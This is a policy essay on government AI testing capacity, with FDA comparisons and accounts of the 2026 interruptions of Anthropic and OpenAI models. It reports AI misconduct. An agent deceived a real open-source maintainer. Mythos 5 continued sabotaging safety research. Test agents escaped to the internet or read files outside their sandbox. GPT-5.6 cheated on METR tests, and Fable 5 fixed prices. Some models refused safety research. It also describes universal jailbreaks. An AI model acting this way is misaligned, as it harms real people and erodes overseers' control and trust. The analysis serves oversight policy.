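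That limit may still be far too low, because the researchers counted deaths from voluntary reports to the FDA by patients, doctors and companies. For Vioxx, a painkiller on sale from 1999 to 2004, those reports suggested about 1,350 deaths. In a 2005 study in The Lancet, David Graham and colleagues used health records to estimate that Vioxx had caused at least 88,000 serious cases of heart disease, about 44% of them fatal. That would be more than 38,000 deaths and, at about 16 years lost per death, more than 600,000 years of life lost.

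An FDA official dismissed Graham's figures as the product of a model's assumptions, and nobody knows whether a slower FDA would have rejected Vioxx. But if the figures are even roughly right, wrongly approving one popular product can cancel out the benefit of years of faster approvals. The same could be true of leading AI models, which have hundreds of millions of users.

### The longer wait for the first product of its kind

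Having enough staff does not help much if they do not know what to ask for. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device in the United States waited 7.2 months (about 34%) longer than the companies that followed with similar devices.

Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell noticeably once the FDA had published objective guidelines for judging that kind of device. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about what evidence the FDA would accept, rather than from the difficulty of assessing new technology. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be first with a new kind of device, probably because they could least afford to wait.

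Writing useful guidelines for a device requires knowing it well, so the argument for clear rules is also an argument for expertise. However, the FDA often writes guidelines after learning from the first applicant, so part of the improvement may come from experience the agency would have gained anyway.

*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) studied 766 drugs and found that the FDA favoured early treatments for a disease. Large companies also got faster approvals, mainly because reviewers knew them from earlier applications. This partly supports Vice President JD Vance's suspicion that regulation helps established companies, although the study attributed their advantage more to familiarity than to influence over the agency.

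### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known recent evidence that regulation slows innovation comes from France. Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, so a firm with 49 has a reason not to grow. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used patents to compare innovation by firms on either side of this threshold.

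The share of firms that innovated dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Firms just below the threshold also increased their innovation less than other firms when demand for their products grew. The economists fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns and estimated that the rules reduced French innovation by about 5.4%. The loss was mostly in small improvements, because a major invention gave a firm enough to gain to make growing past the threshold worthwhile.

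The study measures how strict the rules are, and a firm that hires its fiftieth employee takes on the same legal duties whether the labour inspectors are experts or novices. The result is a good reason to be careful about AI laws that apply above a certain size, since developers might stay just below the threshold, but it is no reason to think that dismissing government testers would help anyone innovate.

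Greater regulatory capacity could still raise the cost of a strict rule. If inspectors are too few or too poorly trained to notice violations, some firms will ignore the rule and avoid the cost of complying. Hiring more inspectors would then slow innovation further, but it is better to repeal a bad rule than to enforce it weakly.

### The 2025 job cuts at the FDA

In spring 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, but said it would spare the people who review drugs and medical devices. The cuts are therefore better evidence of what happens when a regulator loses support staff than when it loses reviewers.

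Some FDA decisions were late after the cuts. In June 2025 the drug company KalVista said the FDA would miss its deadline for a treatment for a rare swelling disorder and had cited a heavy workload and limited resources. The FDA approved the treatment within about three weeks. One late decision doesn't show that the average review became slower, and the FDA had also missed some deadlines before the cuts.

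The government kept reviewers whose dismissal would have saved taxpayers relatively little, since industry fees pay for many of them, and would have delayed products that companies were waiting to sell. Government AI testers are less protected from cuts because Congress funds them and an American company can usually release its model without their testing.

### How Fable and Mythos went offline

In June 2026, the US government twice interrupted the release of leading AI models. The dates below come from the companies and press reports.

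| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regain access to Mythos 5; OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
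| 9 July | OpenAI's date for the public release of GPT-5.6 |

The two Anthropic models are the same underlying system, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of those safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government contacted Anthropic the next day and gave it 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

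The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable was offline for about 19 days.

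Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, but it is less clear whose judgement it reflected. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the US testing centre's job. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order because the law did not require them to for this kind of order (S&P Global, 2026).

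Kessler's description of the centre's role is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that the centre's tests seem to have had little influence. Transformer also reported that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Officials may have been worried about Chinese access as well as the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for export controls before Anthropic released Fable. Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to an earlier version of Mythos, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported this connection.

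The controls ended with an agreement. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers from the US centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when the government forced the model offline. But the centre has published no assessment of its own, so this is only the company's account.

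### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case went more smoothly, partly because the government acted before the release. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval.

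OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said it did not want this process to become the "long-term default". The limited preview lasted 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July. On 7 July a source said the government had cleared the model for a wide release, and OpenAI announced that the release would follow two days later.

The testers had a clearer role this time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the US centre ran additional tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. The White House denied having approved anything. An official said, "No such permission is required or granted," and pointed out that the executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing.

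That accurately describes the order, but companies had just seen what could happen without the government's agreement. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. For at least a few weeks, the United States had something close to a requirement for government approval before release, although no law provided for one.

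### Whether more expertise would have shortened the interruptions

Several analysts blamed a lack of expertise. Bailey (2026) argues in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the government may not have the in-house capacity to judge frontier AI risks quickly enough. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue more broadly in *The Next Mythos Moments* that when civilian agencies cannot assess a danger, politicians may see no option but a crackdown, and the decision may fall to intelligence agencies that prefer secrecy and central control.

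The first day of the Anthropic case fits this argument well. The important question was whether Amazon's technique gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one attack demonstration that Fable had produced.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but government testers could have checked it, probably in a day or two if they already had the other models set up. If the result had held up, officials would have had a good reason to ask for a fix while Fable stayed online.

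Expertise might also have helped in the negotiations. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could get around, but many security specialists say no developer knows how to build them. An official who understood this could have proposed a more realistic standard, such as blocking the techniques that give attackers the most help. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a way to score the severity of such techniques. The score would depend on how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to find and use.

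This resembles the problem Stern found with medical devices. Anthropic's models were among the first that officials thought dangerous enough to restrict, and nobody had published the criteria for restricting them. Publishing criteria might have saved more time than adding testers.

However, the decision-makers seem to have made little use of the experts they had. Lutnick's letter came one day after Jassy's call to Bessent, which left little time to consult the testers. If the main worry was Chinese access to Mythos, a better test of Fable's safeguards would not have settled it. It also would not have repaired relations between Anthropic and an administration that had been fighting the company for months. Axios reported at the time that Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed over who should lead the response.

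More testers could have shortened the delay to GPT-5.6's full launch, because Lutnick was apparently waiting for tests to finish. But they could have shortened it by at most 13 days, the length of the whole delay. Some of that wait might have happened without any government request, because OpenAI had said that its own staff would spend two more weeks trying to break the model before the full launch (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

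A better-informed government could therefore probably have avoided much of the Anthropic interruption, provided that its leaders had listened.

Better tests could also have lengthened the interruption. If the centre had found a more serious weakness in Fable, careful officials would have kept the model offline until Anthropic fixed it. That would have been a success for oversight, even though it would count as a delay.

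### The cost of intervening at all

People who distrust government control of AI argue instead that there would have been no interruptions if officials had not stepped in. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that anything that stops technology development will "leave the U.S. behind", because criminals ignore export rules. He thought the government should help organisations defend their computers instead of policing models.

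The damage may extend beyond the lost days. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the controls signaled to the world that it should not build its future on American AI. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own systems. A foreign bank that has lost access to a model overnight may choose a less capable one that the US government cannot turn off.

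Critics also objected to how the government used its power. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials can favour one company over its rivals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought the export control letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the law it relied on was not designed for models that people use over the internet.

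These critics are right that a shortage of testers was not the immediate cause of Fable going offline. A government with fewer powers and no testers would have left the model online, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that this would have done little harm in this case.

However, no government is likely to keep to such a policy. This administration came to office opposed to AI regulation, and the president ruled out mandatory licensing ten days before the Fable order, but the administration intervened once officials became frightened. Even David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser and a prominent opponent of AI regulation, had conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side". Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that people who want light regulation should build expertise now, so that a frightened government has milder options than a ban.

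The interruptions did not obviously slow American AI development either. Anthropic lost sales and OpenAI lost time in the market, but both could keep working on their next models. The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees may have slowed some research, though they could still use the company's other models. Even a complete halt to work at both companies for 13 or 19 days would have used up only a small part of America's estimated lead of three to eight months over China.

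### When the older evidence applies to AI

The results for drug reviewers apply to AI mainly where a company must wait for a regulator's decision before releasing a model, as FDA applicants do. A company that can release its model whenever it chooses gains no time from faster tests.

Some officials have wanted the government to approve AI models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, called for oversight like the FDA's, in which companies would have to prove a model safe first. If AI reviews took as long as drug approvals did in 2002, about 14 months, American companies would lose their whole lead over China unless Chinese companies faced a similar wait. Staffing would then matter a great deal, because the 3.3 months that the FDA saved with each 100 extra staff is about as long as the lower estimate of that lead.

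AI reviews would probably be much shorter than drug reviews, since they do not need years of clinical data and testers can run many tests in parallel. The exact drug figures therefore do not apply to AI, but a busy AI review body could likewise slow down sharply if it lost staff, as in the queue described earlier.

Even if AI models needed approval before release, testers could shorten the wait only if the decision depended on their work, as it largely does at the FDA. Officials would also need to set the criteria for passing in advance. Otherwise, each new kind of model could face the extra wait that Stern found for the first medical device of its kind.

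A deadline would limit the delay, but it could also lead tired staff to approve whatever is on their desks as time runs out, as Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn suspected happened in drug reviews. Congress gave the FDA money for more reviewers along with its deadlines. Of those two measures, deadlines would be the more dangerous one for an AI law to copy alone.

Mistakes can also be easier to correct in AI than in medicine. Anthropic could change Fable's safeguards for all its users at once, so a short review followed by close monitoring might be enough for a model that runs on its developer's computers. Open-weight models are more like drugs that patients have already swallowed, because nobody can recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect frightened officials to be especially tempted to block open-weight models. They want the US centre to develop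 tests for these models now, because it could not produce reliable ones during a crisis.

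## Whether government testing makes AI safer, and who else could do it

Quick decisions by officials don't necessarily make AI safer. Government testers improve safety only if they find flaws that companies and their private testers would have missed, or persuade companies to fix flaws they would otherwise have left in place. Much of the evidence is in system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe how they tested them.

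### What UK testers found in GPT-5.6

OpenAI and Anthropic both let UK AISI try to jailbreak their leading models in 2026. Jailbreaking means getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. The most worrying jailbreaks are universal. They work on many different forbidden requests, so an attacker does not need a new jailbreak for each step of an attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. These jailbreaks got the model to carry out long cyberattack tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The testers often developed a jailbreak within hours, and using it did not seem to make the model less skilled.

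OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that the institute reported. The institute expects further testing to uncover similar ones. That is reasonable, because The Decoder reported that the institute had also found a universal jailbreak in the previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI seems to be fixing individual jailbreaks without removing the underlying weakness.

Four private firms also attacked OpenAI's safeguards for over a month. OpenAI says it dealt with all of their findings before the launch, but doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks they found. The company also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on an automated search for jailbreaks. The best one let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but after OpenAI improved the safeguards, it let the model complete none.

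The institute's jailbreaks were probably more effective, because they worked on long tasks, though OpenAI gives no success rate for them. If so, government testers found something that a very expensive internal search missed. The four private firms may also have found it.

The institute also measures what models can do. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which GPT-5.6 completed in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Irregular, a private security lab, judged the new model equal to or slightly better than the old one at cyberattacks. The institute's result suggests a bigger improvement, but with so few attempts, two equally capable models would differ by that much about 7% of the time by chance.

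### What they found in Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The table shows what each tester achieved when trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step attacks, but not reliably whole tasks |
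| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | About ten days on two methods | No universal jailbreak; one strategy that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, and others for simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
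| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No answers to single harmful questions |

The public bounty and most of the private firms' work used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with very similar safeguards.

Anthropic had expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. UK AISI's testers got answers to single questions within hours, while the unnamed partner got none. This suggests that the institute's testers are better than someone who only tries published methods, which is not a very high standard. Trajectory Labs also got some answers to single questions, and its Firefox attack completed a full task, which the institute had not done reliably. So a good private firm can match government testers at least sometimes.

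The institute warned against judging the safeguards by how long its testers took, because they had little time and had to adapt their methods. Anthropic released Fable 5 while this testing was still underway, and reported no fix for the institute's jailbreak in the system card. That June, Amazon's researchers also found a way around the safeguards, so useful findings can come from outsiders who work for neither a government nor a testing firm.

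UK AISI's most distinctive finding came from testing Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable without some of its safeguards. Testers placed Mythos 5 in the middle of a simulated task in which it appeared to have already begun undermining AI safety research. It continued to do so 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and 1% for Opus 4.8. Based on its own tests, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.

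The institute was unsure how far this result applied to ordinary use, because the model never began such sabotage unprompted. Anthropic published the result but still judged the risk from the model's behaviour to be very low. Readers learned something new from the finding, but it did not visibly affect the release.

An earlier finding may have had more effect. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found no confirmed sabotage, but two Anthropic models often refused to help with safety research. Anthropic now measures such refusals itself, and Mythos 5 refused less than any model Anthropic had previously tested. The institute may have prompted this work, though Anthropic might have noticed the problem anyway.

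### What the US centre has found

Transformer noted that neither system card credits the US centre with finding a vulnerability. But OpenAI's card doesn't mention the centre, even though the centre's staff tested GPT-5.6 before the public launch. System cards are therefore a poor record of what the centre found. A testing body that reports only to other officials will look less productive in them than one that lets companies publish its results.

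The centre's older work is easier to judge. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that the centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over the user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that American government testers have made a product safer, although a private security firm might have found the same flaws.

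Later that month, the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek had little reason to publish such a result. An independent body probably adds the most when a developer would not commission or publish the test itself.

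### How to measure what others would have missed

Companies could help settle the question by publishing which testers found which flaws. If private testers found 12 flaws in a model and government testers found 8, with 4 on both lists, then government testers found 4 flaws that the private testers missed.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws exist, using a method that biologists use to count animals by catching them twice. If the first group finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is:

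a × b / m

In this example, that is 12 × 8 / 4, or 24 flaws. Together the two groups have found 16 different flaws, so about 8 remain unfound. If all 8 of the government's flaws had been on the private list, the estimated total would be only 12, and the government testers would have found nothing new but added confidence that few flaws were left.

The method assumes that the groups work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, some flaws are harder to find than others, and both groups tend to miss the hardest, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Even a rough estimate would be useful, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published the overlap between their testers' findings.

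### A government test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered dangerous behaviour by accident. It was running a cybersecurity challenge with agents based on several models, and some of the agents began acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs.

Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). One agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project, then posed as other people to press its maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute told CNN's Liu and Gold that it had never seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was responsible for a couple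 of the other actions.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the companies' cyber safeguards. Testers have good reasons to do both, since a model with safeguards on or without its normal tools may seem less capable than it is. But this setup also allowed the agents to cause harm. Security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, according to the technical report quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026).

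The institute also had some warning before the July incident. OpenAI's system card, published on 9 July, mentions an earlier test in which GPT-5.6 ran code on an outside service and triggered a security alert at the institute. After the incident, the institute said it would add real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests. It also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

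Researchers then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved this way, and the institute published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The model apparently had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it, so giving agents clearer information about their targets would probably not be enough to prevent a repeat.

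Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay. They also said more often that they were in a test, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. Anthropic's own simulations also showed improvement. Ticong reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that these figures do not predict how the models behave outside the simulation.

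Private testing has created the same kind of danger. Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, all built by one private partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic missed the fourth incident when it first searched its transcripts, and it was discovered only as staff prepared records for the research organisation METR. Anthropic also reported that an external partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

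Testing dangerous models safely takes security staff as well as people who know how to question a model. A government that cut its security staff but kept its testing programme could make AI less safe, because an agent could escape without anyone noticing for days.

### When finding a flaw prevents harm

Fixing a flaw that testers found may not reduce harm, because attackers might never have discovered it or might have used another jailbreak instead. Unlike criminals, UK AISI's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and immediately learn which messages the safeguards had flagged. But criminals can keep trying for months after a model's release, while testers may have only a few days before it.

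Universal jailbreaks are worth fixing even if others remain, since each fix forces attackers to find another. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange will face a rapidly growing amount of work. The fixes therefore probably prevent some harm, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. A useful first step would be for OpenAI to report how often the institute's jailbreaks worked before and after its fixes, as it did for the jailbreak it found in its own search.

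Comparing countries would not settle the matter either, because a developer's fix protects users everywhere. A country that tested nothing might therefore have no more AI accidents than Britain, and its government could wrongly conclude that testing was useless.

### Who could replace government testers

The alternatives differ in their access to models, their independence from companies, and the secret information they can use, which includes companies' technical details and classified knowledge about weapons and foreign attackers.

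| Substitute | Access | Independence | Secret information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the voluntary pact | Whatever the company allows | Weak | Company secrets, if it shares them |
| Industry safety board | Potentially very good | Weak, unless outsiders control it | Company secrets |
| Evaluators chosen by companies | Often very good | Varies by firm and contract | Many company secrets, few classified ones |
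| Licensed private auditors | Good, if the licensing rules guarantee it | Better, if the company can't choose its auditor | Both kinds, if staff have security clearance |
| California and New York | Mainly documents and incident reports | Good | Some confidential company reports |
| Another country's institute | Often very good, but easy to withdraw | Good | Its own government's classified information |

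The voluntary pact of September 2026, officially called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is the newest of these. According to TechSpot, the outside auditors would check that companies' internal controls work and that models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Companies also agreed to fix problems promptly. The pact addresses the kind of behaviour UK AISI saw in July.

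President Trump called the pact "morally binding", but companies seem free to choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. If a company hired a lenient auditor, or none, the public might never know. Trump also promised a board to oversee AI safety but did not say who would be on it, so it is unclear who would check whether companies kept their promises.

The board could become a self-regulatory body, through which the industry sets and enforces its own rules. Companies might share more with it than with the government, including details of jailbreaks that could affect several of their models. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have already begun drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. But the body's members would have a reason to go easy on each other. American accountants largely policed their own audits of public companies until 2002, when, after the Enron scandal, Congress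 created an independent board to inspect auditors.

### Evaluators chosen by the companies

Private evaluators already do much of the work that government testers do. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 for biological risks, and Apollo Research tested it for scheming. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI let the four private firms that did its jailbreak testing see the safeguards' internal reasoning, much as it did for UK AISI. Some of these firms have worked on many OpenAI launches, so they don't have to start from scratch each time.

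That long relationship could also make a firm reluctant to lose a customer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. This is too strong, because UK AISI also evaluates models, although companies decide whether to give it access.

Evaluators chosen by AI companies have produced some unwelcome results. METR reported that GPT-5.6 cheated so often in a test of software skills that it did not consider the score a robust measure of the model's ability. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 was the only model to start fixing prices in a simulated business competition. OpenAI and Anthropic published these findings in their system cards, which counts in favour of both the companies and the evaluators, but readers can't tell how many unwelcome results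 the companies left out.

Classified knowledge is the hardest part of government testing to replace. A private firm can hire excellent biologists and hackers, but it usually cannot find out which weapons designs or attack methods worry intelligence agencies. The government could share such information with cleared contractors, as long as it kept its own experts to check the contractors' work.

### Licensed auditors

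The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would give private auditing firmer legal backing. Transformer reports that frontier developers would have to hire an auditor licensed by the US centre, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Licensing would help exclude incompetent auditors, but a company could still look for the most agreeable licensed auditor.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that an auditor would not depend on pleasing a particular customer. An industry fee would help pay for the audits. However, the fee would be optional, and a company with something to hide could choose not to join.

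The federation also argues for private auditors on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. If so, the clearinghouse might suffer from political pressure too, because the government would directly oversee the auditors. The clearinghouse would also need officials who could recognise a poor audit. Licensed auditors could therefore do much of the testing for a small government team, but they would be a poor substitute if that team lost all its experts.

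### State laws

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties, including quick reporting of serious incidents. Unlike the voluntary pact, these laws are binding, and a president cannot order state officials to withhold their findings.

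Neither law requires a state to test models itself. State officials mostly learn what companies already know and choose to report accurately, so the laws alone would not uncover a jailbreak that a company had missed. They could still complement testing well, because a developer that must describe its precautions in public has a reason to commission better evaluations, and testers can learn from incident reports what to look for. California could also build its own testing team, but it would have to compete with the companies for staff and would have less classified information than the federal government.

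### Relying on another country

Americans already benefit from UK AISI's testing, and the institute has no reason to protect an American company or president from embarrassment. It also gets unusually good access. Anthropic, for example, gave it non-public data on the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which helped its testers build more realistic scenarios. The British and American bodies have agreed to share research and model testing, so US officials can learn from British results without publishing anything.

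The arrangement is easy to interrupt. In September 2026, Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, Ticong reported, citing the Financial Times. Only selected American organisations could use the model at the time. The White House had asked that month for new models to be temporarily kept from the institute, which may explain the decision. Testing after a release can still find flaws, but users are exposed to those flaws until the company fixes them.

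Smaller countries have fewer options. A Norwegian research centre reviewed Anthropic's system card for two models instead of evaluating the models directly. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results rested on in-house methods or settings not publicly available. Even a country that buys all its AI from abroad needs a few experts who can notice this, because otherwise it has to take the developer's word for how safe the model is.

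## How national oversight bodies compare in money, staff and powers

Few governments employ many AI testers. Britain has more than the United States or the EU, while the EU has the strongest legal powers of the three. The United States is behind in both testers and powers, although most leading AI developers are American. China divides the work among so many agencies that its total capacity is hard to estimate.

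| | UK AISI | US centre | EU AI Office | China's agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £60 million (2026/27), with £120 million more promised in October 2026 | $10 million (fiscal 2026), plus about $5 million from a loan | €46.5 million (2025 estimate) | No combined figure |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | Unknown, probably dozens | 145 in total, including 38 in the AI safety unit (July 2026) | Unknown |
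| Access to models | Voluntary; interrupted for 17 days in September 2026 | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release (June 2026) | Can demand access (since August 2026) | Security assessment before a public chatbot launches (since 2023) |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Fines and withdrawal from the market (since August 2026) | Can suspend a public service (since 2023) |
| Publications | Frequent research and some model assessments (to November 2026) | Guidance, but few model assessments since June 2026 | Mostly guidelines and codes of practice (to 2026) | Mostly standards (to November 2026) |

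The columns are not strictly comparable. The US column leaves out the NSA and the Department of Energy, which also assess models, so it understates the US government's total capacity. The EU budget covers the whole AI Office, including units that promote European AI.

### Britain's budget and what it buys

UK AISI still describes its budget as £66 million per financial year, but that was the figure for 2025/26. DSIT (2025), its parent science department, planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which the department described as enough to maintain current operations. The plan would have cut the budget by 9% at first, and by more in real terms as prices rose. At 2% annual inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26.

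The government has since changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for the institute but does not specify the period it covers. If the institute spent the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

The same package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory will not oversee either company, but the British government will accept a large contribution from two companies whose models UK AISI tests.

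Besides testing models, the AI Security Institute studies how to make them safer and has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. In a published comparison of open-weight and closed models, it found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Other governments can use findings like this to estimate how long they have to prepare after a closed model gains a dangerous ability.

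In a November 2026 letter to the prime minister, the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This message was unwelcome to AI companies, but the letter is weaker evidence that the institute is independent of ministers, because Andy Burnham had asked it to publish the letter, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

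### Six times or eight times the American budget

The Associated Press story on ABC News put UK AISI's budget at about eight times the US centre's. A few months earlier, Transformer had reported that UK AISI had almost six times the centre's funding. Both figures can be right, because the two reports seem to have used different years for Britain and different totals for the United States.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the extra £120 million to $161 million, which implies an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the possible comparisons are:

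| British budget | Compared with $10 million (appropriation only) | Compared with $15 million (including the loan) |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million, or $89 million (2025/26) | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million, or $81 million (2026/27) | 8.1 times | 5.4 times |

Transformer counted the loan, and its "almost six times" matches the older British figure. The Associated Press counted only the appropriation, and its "one-eighth" matches the newer British figure. The total with the loan better reflects what the centre could spend in fiscal 2026, but the loan is temporary, so the appropriation is a better guide to the funding it can rely on.

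Even if Congress passed the bill that authorises $20 million a year and then provided the money, a British budget of £100 million (about $134 million) would be 6.7 times as large.

UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the centre, according to Transformer, but its lead in money is probably larger. If the centre spent $15 million entirely on staff, it could employ about 43 people at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 each. Britain spends some of its extra money on grants and research instead of more testers.

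### The $850 million comparison

The Institute for Progress's figure of $850 million a year, for an American centre with the same share of government spending as UK AISI, depends on this calculation:

UK AISI's budget ÷ British government spending × US government spending

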